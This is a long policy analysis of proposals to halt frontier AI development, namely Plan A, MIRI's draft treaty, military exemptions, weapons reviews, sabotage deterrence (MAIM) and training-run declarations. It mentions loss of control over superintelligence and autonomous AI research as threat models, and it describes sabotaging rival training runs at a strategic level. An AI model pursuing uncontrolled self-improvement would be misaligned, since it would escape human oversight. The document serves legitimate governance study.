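In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* laid out what the group calls Plan A, as a year-by-year story running to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. Lawfare's podcast on AI policy described the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go. In the story, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

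The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text but speaks only for himself, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips. They tell the few firms that design and make the chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors to check. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power demands of large data centres. Finally, they move all the chips to declared data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can enter. Equipment at these sites would show both governments what the chips were doing. Alexander says it would take another year or two to develop.

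Training continues at the whitesites, which is the main difference from a full halt. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep building models for business, but with a ceiling on what the models can do. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Progress stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. The two countries then use these systems, confined to guarded data centres, to work out how to make more capable ones safe. MIRI's draft, by contrast, bans anything above the fixed threshold without special permission, and Scher and colleagues would keep that ban until safety researchers had built up a record of success over many years.

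Plan A's moving ceiling would shorten the lead a military could gain by cheating. If the legal limit stays at $10^{24}$ FLOP for decades, a defence ministry that secretly trains a model at $10^{25}$ may have the best new model in the world. Under Plan A, the same ministry would soon fall behind what everyone else could lawfully use unless it kept expanding its secret project. However, lawful progress would also help the ministry, which could copy the newest published methods.

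Alexander gives three reasons against a longer halt. First, agreements collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Second, a secret military project would have more time to catch up. The AI Futures Project assumes that China could hide 1.5% of its chips and would then need more than a decade to catch up. Third, as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model might eventually fit on university equipment, which no treaty could police.

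One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong raised the opposite worry, that if Plan A made AI research ideas public, somebody would probably find a far more efficient way to train AI. The commenter proposed confining advanced work to researchers with security clearances, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it in secret, since governments can build larger hidden projects than anyone else.

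The exchange shows that anyone who wants a halt to cover armed forces must choose between publishing the research, which helps all potential cheats, and restricting it, which leaves the knowledge with the institutions best placed to cheat on a large scale. MIRI's draft has the second problem, because the technical body would collect reports on sensitive research and pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. The commenter who wanted secrecy accepted that it would only gain time. The AI Futures Project does not claim to have settled the matter. One of Plan A's creators replied that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the same document, might even be better.

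Plan A is also vague about how the two governments would reach decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the same forum, calls it half a deal, with plenty of detail on making computing visible but no decision procedures. This matters most for the ceiling. If American generals wanted to raise it to counter a new Chinese weapon and Beijing refused, the two sides would need a rule for what happened next. MIRI's draft has a clear but rigid rule that the limits stay where they are unless there is consensus to change them.

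### Small states and states that stay out

An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Smaller countries would therefore have to join the agreement, or at least be unable to compete.

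In a post on LessWrong, MIRI's governance team acknowledges that monitoring is expensive for small economies, which have less intelligence capacity. It proposes that large members do the early, costly work and then help with money and expertise. Under Article III, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the technical body's regular budget. Small members would also get supervised access to the coalition's computing.

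Voting power may be harder to settle than money. Under the November draft, the two council members can amend the whole treaty by agreeing with each other, while the other members can only make recommendations. A small state would therefore submit its data centres to foreign inspection under rules that two powers could later rewrite. The sister draft instead gives every member one vote at an annual conference. Plan A would make other countries observers with little or no vote, in exchange for data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats these countries as convenient geography rather than as sovereign states.

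States that refuse to join create a different problem, which partly concerns the members' own armed forces. MIRI's team warns that a member could secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement, where inspectors have no right to go. Skilled researchers might also move to such countries. The draft therefore forbids members and their citizens from supporting prohibited research anywhere, whether through funding, hosting, teaching or equipment. MIRI's team also wants researchers to risk arrest if they go abroad to evade the rules.

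The main defence against outsiders is to deny them chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. Three companies dominate production of the memory these chips use. If the countries that host these firms all joined, along with China, an outsider could not replace its chips as they wore out, and its computing capacity would shrink every year.

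Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because, as they admit in their commentary, it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The better argument is that chips are harder to get than bomb material. North Korea could mine its own uranium and produce plutonium in its own reactor, whereas no country can yet make leading AI chips without foreign suppliers. But China is trying to build its own complete supply chain, so the argument works only if China joins the agreement, and Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

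### A secret project by a member

The draft does not claim that it would stop every covert military programme. It names secret state-backed projects inside the coalition as one of the two main threats to the agreement, the other being countries outside the coalition, and says it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. It also foresees leaders having to weigh the danger that a rival's secret project succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

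This is a large admission, because a leader who came to fear the first danger more would have a reason to leave or cheat, which brings back the spiral of suspicion from the case against a halt. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project could be discovered in many separate ways. It has to obtain chips, its buildings use power, and its staff may talk. They are much less confident about detecting a small team that looks for an entirely different way of building AI, which might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

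The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, an outsider's digest of the plan, the group overwhelmingly expects a covert Chinese project to fail if verification works as intended and competent people carry it out. The first condition is a lot to assume, because engineers have yet to develop part of the equipment.

Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but expect that governments may build them as they realise how superintelligence would affect their power. If a halt were agreed after that, hidden sites would already exist. They therefore urge governments to start tracking chips now and not to build covert data centres, neither of which requires a treaty.

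### Breakout

A state can also break an agreement openly. Both designs leave the world's AI chips in existence, either running permitted models or sitting idle, so a government that decided to race could start training on its chips the same day. Stopping it would depend on whether other governments could act in time, and better detection would not help because everyone would already know.

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 40% use, would pass MIRI's $10^{24}$ FLOP threshold for banned training in about seven hours and match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in 11 days. Under the draft's dispute procedure, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days the data centre could perform 17 times the threshold amount of training. A training ceiling therefore does little to slow a state that has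 stopped obeying it. These figures do not show that a breakout would succeed within days, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.

Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against dismantling because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think good monitoring and firm enforcement would be enough. Plan A is more exposed to breakout than MIRI's draft because its members keep training models close to the ceiling and would have skilled teams and recent methods ready.

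Some measures would gain time without destroying the chips. Slow cables would force a government to rewire its data centres before it could train efficiently. The council could limit chip production so that no member built up a large surplus. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options they left out of the draft: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences, and data centres located in third countries, which could seize or destroy them. A defence ministry would have good reason to refuse a foreign off switch on computers it might need in a war.

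The remaining option is force. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips into a few known places makes them easier to watch and disable, and that a government has less reason to break out if it expects to lose its data centres for doing so. Plan A has a similar idea, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Friedman doubts that this would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some of each side's weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. Exposed data centres would not survive, so in a crisis, or even a false alarm, each government might feel pressure to use its own before losing them, or to destroy the other side's first.

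## The case for exempting defence and governing it separately

MIRI's draft and Plan A would both bind armed forces, whereas governments that write rules for AI have mostly left defence out of them. Supporters of this exemption want civilian rules to exclude national security. Armed forces would instead answer to the laws of war, their own internal reviews and separate talks among states. Under a halt with this exemption, companies would have to stop training above the ceiling, but defence ministries could lawfully continue exempt programmes.

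### What the exemptions cover

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed exemption. Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security unchanged and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work, and whether or not the system is a modified civilian product.

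The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, mentioned only military purposes. Negotiators settled on the longer list in the final stage of the talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The boundaries between these terms are unclear. ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, noted while the Act was still in draft that the EU's treaties seem to treat "military" and "defence" matters as potentially different. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which includes ordinary policing and remains subject to the Act. A government therefore has some freedom to choose the label that suits it.

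The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its Article 3 contains three exclusions:

- *National security.* A state need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
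- *National defence.* Defence matters are outside the treaty altogether, and this exclusion has no conditions attached.
- *Research and development.* Work on systems that nobody can use yet is outside too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding Statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of all the organisation's work. Critics have focused on the national security clause. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers private companies as well as state agencies.

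The UN's scientific panel on AI has a narrower remit. The General Assembly created the 40-member panel in August 2025 to publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities and risks of AI, and limited its work to the non-military domain. The panel cannot regulate anyone, so the exclusion only limits the information it provides. If the parties to a halt relied on the panel to judge which systems were becoming dangerous, they would get no assessment of military ones.

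### A model with both civilian and military uses

Suppose a company trains a large model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals in the EU use it to repair their systems. A defence ministry obtains a copy, trains it further on classified data and uses it to break into an enemy's networks. Later, the police borrow the ministry's version for a fraud investigation.

| Step | EU AI Act | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel |
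|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Largely outside until the company puts the model on the market | Outside as research, unless testing threatens rights | Can assess it |
| Hospitals use it | Inside | Inside | Can assess it |
| The ministry adapts it and attacks with it | Outside | Outside | Cannot assess it |
| The police borrow the ministry's version | Inside | Inside, unless the government invokes national security | Can assess it |

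The AI Act's defence exemption covers only systems that serve defence purposes exclusively. A product that also has civilian customers stays under the Act even if an army uses a copy, and a military system comes back under the Act when somebody uses it for a civilian purpose. The exemption is therefore fairly strict about mixed products, though generous about anything made for defence alone.

The three texts do little to regulate training itself, which makes sense because they are meant to protect patients, suspects and consumers from finished systems. A halt would regulate training, so the same wording would have a different effect in it. Before a training run, the model has no users, only a declared purpose. (The treaties on biological and chemical weapons also depend on purpose.) If the company trained its model for hospitals and armies and exceeded the ceiling, it would break the law.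 If the ministry ordered the same run exclusively for defence, the run would be legal, even with the same code and chips, and perhaps the same engineers. Civilian rules could restrict the model's release if the ministry offered it to hospitals a year later, but the training would already have taken place.

Limiting the exemption to models used exclusively for defence would still raise the government's costs. A company could not sell such a model to anyone else, so the government would have to pay for the entire training run.

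### Why governments want the exemption

The legal argument in the EU starts from sovereignty, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A recital (explanatory paragraph) in the AI Act relies on that article and adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). Governments answer to their voters for defence, and a market regulator lacks the mandate and expertise to decide what an army needs.

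This is a good reason for the EU not to regulate defence, but it does not apply to an international halt. A halt would be a treaty that states had chosen to sign, so it would be part of public international law. Someone who accepts the recital's reasoning could consistently support a halt that covers armed forces.

The argument from secrecy carries over much better. The AI Act requires developers of risky systems to keep technical documentation, enter some systems in a database and report serious incidents. Similar duties could show an adversary what a military system can do and how it fails. A model that searches for software flaws is an awkward case because it produces a list of unrepaired weaknesses, which anyone who obtained the list could exploit. EU law already lets a member state withhold information if disclosing it would harm the state's essential security interests. A defender of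 the exemption can therefore agree that military AI is dangerous and still think that outside supervision would create a new danger.

Defenders also say civilian rules would never pass if they covered armed forces. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* criticises the Council of Europe treaty but describes the treaty's exemptions as the usual ones "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". The United States and Britain signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature. By contrast, only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit endorsed its non-binding declaration on military AI.

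The comparison suggests that including defence reduces the number of signatures, but other factors may explain the difference. The Biden administration signed the treaty, and the Trump administration declined to endorse the declaration. The Council of Europe's Statute would also have kept defence out of the treaty whatever the negotiators wanted. The comparison may also not apply to a halt, which a great power might refuse to sign *because* its rival's armed forces were exempt.

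### Reviews inside defence ministries

If civilian law exempts armed forces, other rules have to govern their use of AI. The oldest that applies to new weapons is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States has not, but it has carried out its own legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

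The reviewers, usually military lawyers, ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For an autonomous drone, they would need test results showing how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, and no outside body checks the work. Many parties to the protocol have no known review procedure.

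Unlike most of these rules, Article 36 applies during development, but the legal question still concerns use. The laws of war do not prohibit training a very capable general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether such a model counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare before an army connects it to something. A review could therefore reject a drone without restricting the model that guides it.

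The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department rewrote in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate. Senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so the ministry's flaw-finding model would fall outside it.

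The department wrote the directive for itself and can change it. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed either, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Meanwhile, on 30 September, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to extend the military's AI and drone capabilities.

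### Military AI summits and the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have tried to agree on common standards at the REAIM summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Hague summit produced a call to action, and the Seoul summit a more practical "blueprint". The A Coruña principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and recommend risk assessments, testing and training for operators. States also agreed to share information about their national oversight where this is consistent with national security. Although that qualification lets each government decide what to reveal, support for the summit documents still fell. China endorsed the call to action but not the blueprint, and the United States endorsed both but refused to endorse the A Coruña principles.

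The UN talks on autonomous weapons are more ambitious because they could produce binding law. States have held them for about thirteen years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), an expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

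Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, asked the conference to open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters report carried in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus among its 128 members, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. Russia's procedural objections had already led to the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine, which is fighting a war with large numbers of drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol (LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026)).

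On 21 November, after an all-night session, the states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

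The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere without the objectors. A group of states did this for landmines in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China still have not joined that ban. A treaty halting frontier AI would leave out the two countries that matter most if the United States and China did not join.

Even if the Geneva talks succeeded completely, they would do little to limit frontier AI development. They concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Some of these weapons use no AI, and a large model on a ministry's servers doesn't select targets unless someone builds it into a weapon. The Red Cross wants states to restrict the development of some autonomous weapons as well as their use, but those restrictions would not cover the general-purpose models behind the weapons.

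### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. Unlike the weapons rules, it deals with training. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attack and biology, and to prevent them from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes three further layers of control: an internal team that tests the safeguards, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

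The accord sets no limit on what the companies may train. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Its text leaves open whether to turn the commitments into law, which "may make sense" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). There is also no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

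Mahmood (2026) objects in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons and is not binding. Still, it may affect military AI indirectly. Google, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, and in May the War Department named them among the suppliers for its classified networks. If they keep their promises, someone will have audited the safeguards around a commercial model before the Pentagon installs a copy. But no armed force signed the accord, so these audits would not cover a model that a defence ministry trained for itself.

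### The Trump-Xi understanding

Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably comply with the second.

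The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

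Beijing's account is more general than Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting names no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but does not confirm that Xi accepted a rule about military decisions.

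The idea would be familiar to both sides. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In March 2026 a spokesperson for China's defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was criticising the American armed forces at the time, and his statement does not define human control.

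A requirement for human involvement can also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves 40 targets an hour has 90 seconds for each, including the time to read the recommendation.

Bessent said explicitly that the understanding would not slow development. According to Frudd, he called the AI race and the rule on human involvement "two very different" matters and said of the race that the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep working at the frontier. A government can consistently accept the rule and stay in the race, because a promise about who gives the order to attack does not restrict how capable the software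 becomes.

### Whether the exemption would swallow the rule

In most industries, a defence exemption leaves the bulk of activity under civilian law. Armies own only a small share of all trucks, for example. Frontier AI is different because it has so few developers, and several of them already supply armed forces. A halt that exempted defence would leave their chips and researchers idle, with the military as their only lawful customer. A defence ministry that hired a tenth of the leading companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff would have 500 experienced people. Given these numbers, Bostrom's worry that an exemption would push AI work into the military sector looks realistic.

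An exempt defence programme would not break the agreement, so better detection would not deter it and nobody could punish it. The United States would have to assume that China's armed forces were making full use of the exemption, and China would assume the same of the United States. Each would then have a strong reason to make full use of it too, and the race that the halt was meant to stop could continue legally.

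Defenders reply that armed forces outside the civilian rules are still subject to law. In a 2020 case about telephone and internet records, the EU's highest court ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. According to Verfassungsblog, case law and other legislation may similarly limit the AI Act's exception. This is a fair answer inside the EU, where a court can overrule a government, but it does not help much with the United States and China, which no international court can compel.

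A better reply is that armed forces currently get their best models from commercial companies, so after a halt a defence ministry would have to build its own laboratory before it could continue development. Even a halt with a large exemption might therefore slow everyone down for a while. As in the earlier example of nine open developers and one secret one, the total danger could fall unless the remaining programme became much more dangerous. An exemption makes that increase more likely, because money and staff can lawfully move into the military programme, but the increase is not certain and would take time.

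The disagreement also depends on what the halt is for. If the main danger is that people will use AI badly, separate rules for hospitals and armies are reasonable, since they use it for different things. But people who want a halt mostly fear that developers will train a system nobody can control. That danger is much the same whether a company or a defence ministry owns the data centre, and a review under Article 36 would not reduce it.

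The record so far gives little reason to expect a separate military agreement later. UN talks on autonomous weapons have made little progress, though they began before the invention of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. Mahmood adds that past treaties between two powers on strategic arms came either when the sides were equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. American policymakers now want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate with China, he writes. Britain does not fit the historical pattern neatly, since it had the world's largest navy when it accepted equality with the United States in battleships in 1922, partly because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans.

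Drafters could also make the exemption narrower. They could let armed forces use existing models under their own rules while keeping the training ceiling for everyone, much as nuclear safeguards exempt submarine fuel but not bombs. MIRI's draft comes close to this. Alternatively, they could exempt a fixed number of chips, whatever their purpose. With 100 H100s at 40% utilisation, a ministry could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of intelligence reports in about 17 hours, but would need 30 years to repeat Llama's original training run.

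But a hundred chips would be far too few for a large armed force. The Pentagon's general AI platform alone has 1.3 million users, and running models for them takes many more chips than adapting a model does. A ministry allowed 10,000 H100s could match Llama's training run in about 110 days if it used them all for training. Other governments would then want to know how the chips were being used, and could find out only through the kind of inspection that defence ministries wanted the exemption to avoid.

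## The case for deterrence or mutual warning instead of a halt

Some strategists assume that no agreement will stop classified work, and ask how rivals could make it less dangerous. One proposal is to threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Another would let both sides keep training large models if they notify each other first. Many people in Washington would rather put off any deal until the United States is much further ahead of China.

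### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers are already close to deterring each other from racing to superintelligence. (Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) If one state built superintelligence alone and lost control of it, every other state would be in danger. If it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, so a government that understands its position has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

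Their escalation ladder begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider tampers with training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly and nobody can tell why. The third step is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

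Proponents of deterrence reject a moratorium for two reasons. Armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger one, and without verification each side would keep developing AI for fear of the other's secret work. Deterrence relies instead on the threat of sabotage, which a rival could make equally against an exempt programme, a covert one or one run by a state outside the agreement. This is the proposal's main attraction as an answer to de facto development.

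MAIM asks more of a government than nuclear deterrence does, however. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government has to strike first, at computers that have not yet harmed anyone, and it has to do so in time. If $v$ is the chance that rivals see the project early enough, $w$ the chance that they are then willing to act, and $s$ the chance that their sabotage works, the chance that they stop the project is

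$$v \times w \times s$$

With each of these at 80%, rivals stop the project about 51% of the time. If secrecy halves $v$ to 40%, the figure drops to 26%. Several hostile rivals would raise the odds, since any one of them could stop the project, but few states have the spies and hackers to try.

### How secrecy and hardening weaken the threat

Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic that espionage would work. They say a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. They also doubt that these companies could ever keep out a superpower. Blocking every route for spies could take years and would mean removing the many Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories.

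But these are facts about commercial companies. A military laboratory on an isolated network, staffed only by citizens with security clearances, has already accepted most of the burdens that Hendrycks and colleagues think would deter a company. It would have a smaller pool of talent, and a spy could still recruit an insider. Even so, MAIM probably works best against the open laboratories that a halt could reach anyway, and worst against classified ones.

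Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence requires security at the leading projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this, since they recommend defences against terrorists and rogue employees rather than against the most capable states. A defence ministry seems very unlikely to deliberately leave its most secret network open to foreign intelligence.

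A government could also protect its project by putting the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the site would be difficult, and expanding it later would be even harder. Rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the government valued. These are good reasons to expect few buried data centres soon, though a government that expected to gain permanent military dominance might think one worth building anyway.

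Partly hardening AI projects against attack may be more dangerous than failing to harden them at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence and cooperation to a race, warns that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would remain, and the paper calls that situation dangerously unstable. A government that could no longer use sabotage or cyberattack would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting the rival finish its project.

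States sometimes attack data centres, even in wars against nuclear powers such as Russia. Mahmood reports that Ukrainian drones recently did considerable damage to three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. But Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence that the United States would bomb a Chinese data centre in peacetime, or that China would bomb an American one.

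The gentler methods can delay a project without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues favour some cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may blame the failure on bad luck. But a government that never learns of the sabotage has no reason to fear more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, so at least some attacks, or credible threats of them, have to be visible.

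Both sides also need to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working 100 times as fast as a person, doing the work of a million researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. A rival that found out three months late would have missed two and a half years of progress at the old speed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly notes that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates its research.

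This red line is hard to see from outside. AI already helps with AI research, so a laboratory could cross the line gradually, with no single event to mark it. Companies release products that show roughly how far they have got, but a classified laboratory releases nothing, and its electricity use does not show whether its chips are automating research or summarising intelligence reports. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project too risky, so in practice the most nervous government would set the limit for everyone.

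Their answer is to use the threat of sabotage to obtain transparency. A state that wants to protect its ordinary data centres has a reason to let rivals inspect them. AI inspectors, an idea they admit is speculative, might one day check a classified site and report only whether it was complying. They also want formal understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. But deterrence would then need negotiated limits and a way to check them, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. With inspections added, it would come close to MIRI's draft treaty, which also allows members to attack data centres as a last resort.

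Barnett and Scher work at MIRI and favour a halt, but they don't rate the sabotage regime as the worst option. They think it carries a medium risk of losing control of AI, while an American race to superintelligence and light regulation both carry a high one. But they rate the risk of war as high under the sabotage regime and low under an internationally coordinated halt. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a way to give states time to build up verification.

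### Declaring large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a possible arrangement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above an agreed amount of compute before starting it. A large run would be illegal only if it was undeclared or unmonitored. Laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, meaning inspection under rules that shield unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Daley presents this as a test case for thinking about verification rather than a plan ready to implement.

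Daley's rules would restrict armed forces much less than a cap would. Under MIRI's draft, a defence ministry could not train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but under Daley's rules it could do so if it declared the run and accepted some monitoring. States should therefore be less tempted to cheat. A state that successfully cheats on a cap gets a model that nobody else is allowed to build, whereas here it could train the same model legally and would gain only surprise by hiding it. However, monitors would have to pick out an undeclared run from many lawful ones, while under a cap they can treat any very large run as a violation.

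According to Daley, the arrangement makes sense only if both countries expect development to continue and neither thinks a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. The burden of an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also outweigh the benefit of concealment.

Suppose one country is eight months ahead, and a declaration gives its rival four months' notice of a model that the rival would otherwise have discovered only on its release. If the rival uses the notice to start a matching effort, the lead could shrink to four months. A government that expects leads to be temporary may think this a fair exchange for equal notice of its rival's plans. But if it believes that an eight-month lead would secure permanent dominance, it will refuse, because losing four of those months could mean losing that dominance. Daley acknowledges that the country behind might welcome the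 deal for the same reason. Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because the leading country would refuse before there was anything to inspect.

Even a leader that signed might worry about sabotage, because declaring a large run reveals to rivals where and when it will take place. Mutual warning and MAIM could work together if governments agreed not to attack declared runs. Without such an agreement, each side would have a strong reason not to declare its most important runs.

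Daley accepts that training compute is only a rough indicator of danger, whether it triggers a declaration or a ban. A state could also split one run among several firms. Because discovery after training comes too late, Daley wants checks during training and a fast way to challenge suspicious activity.

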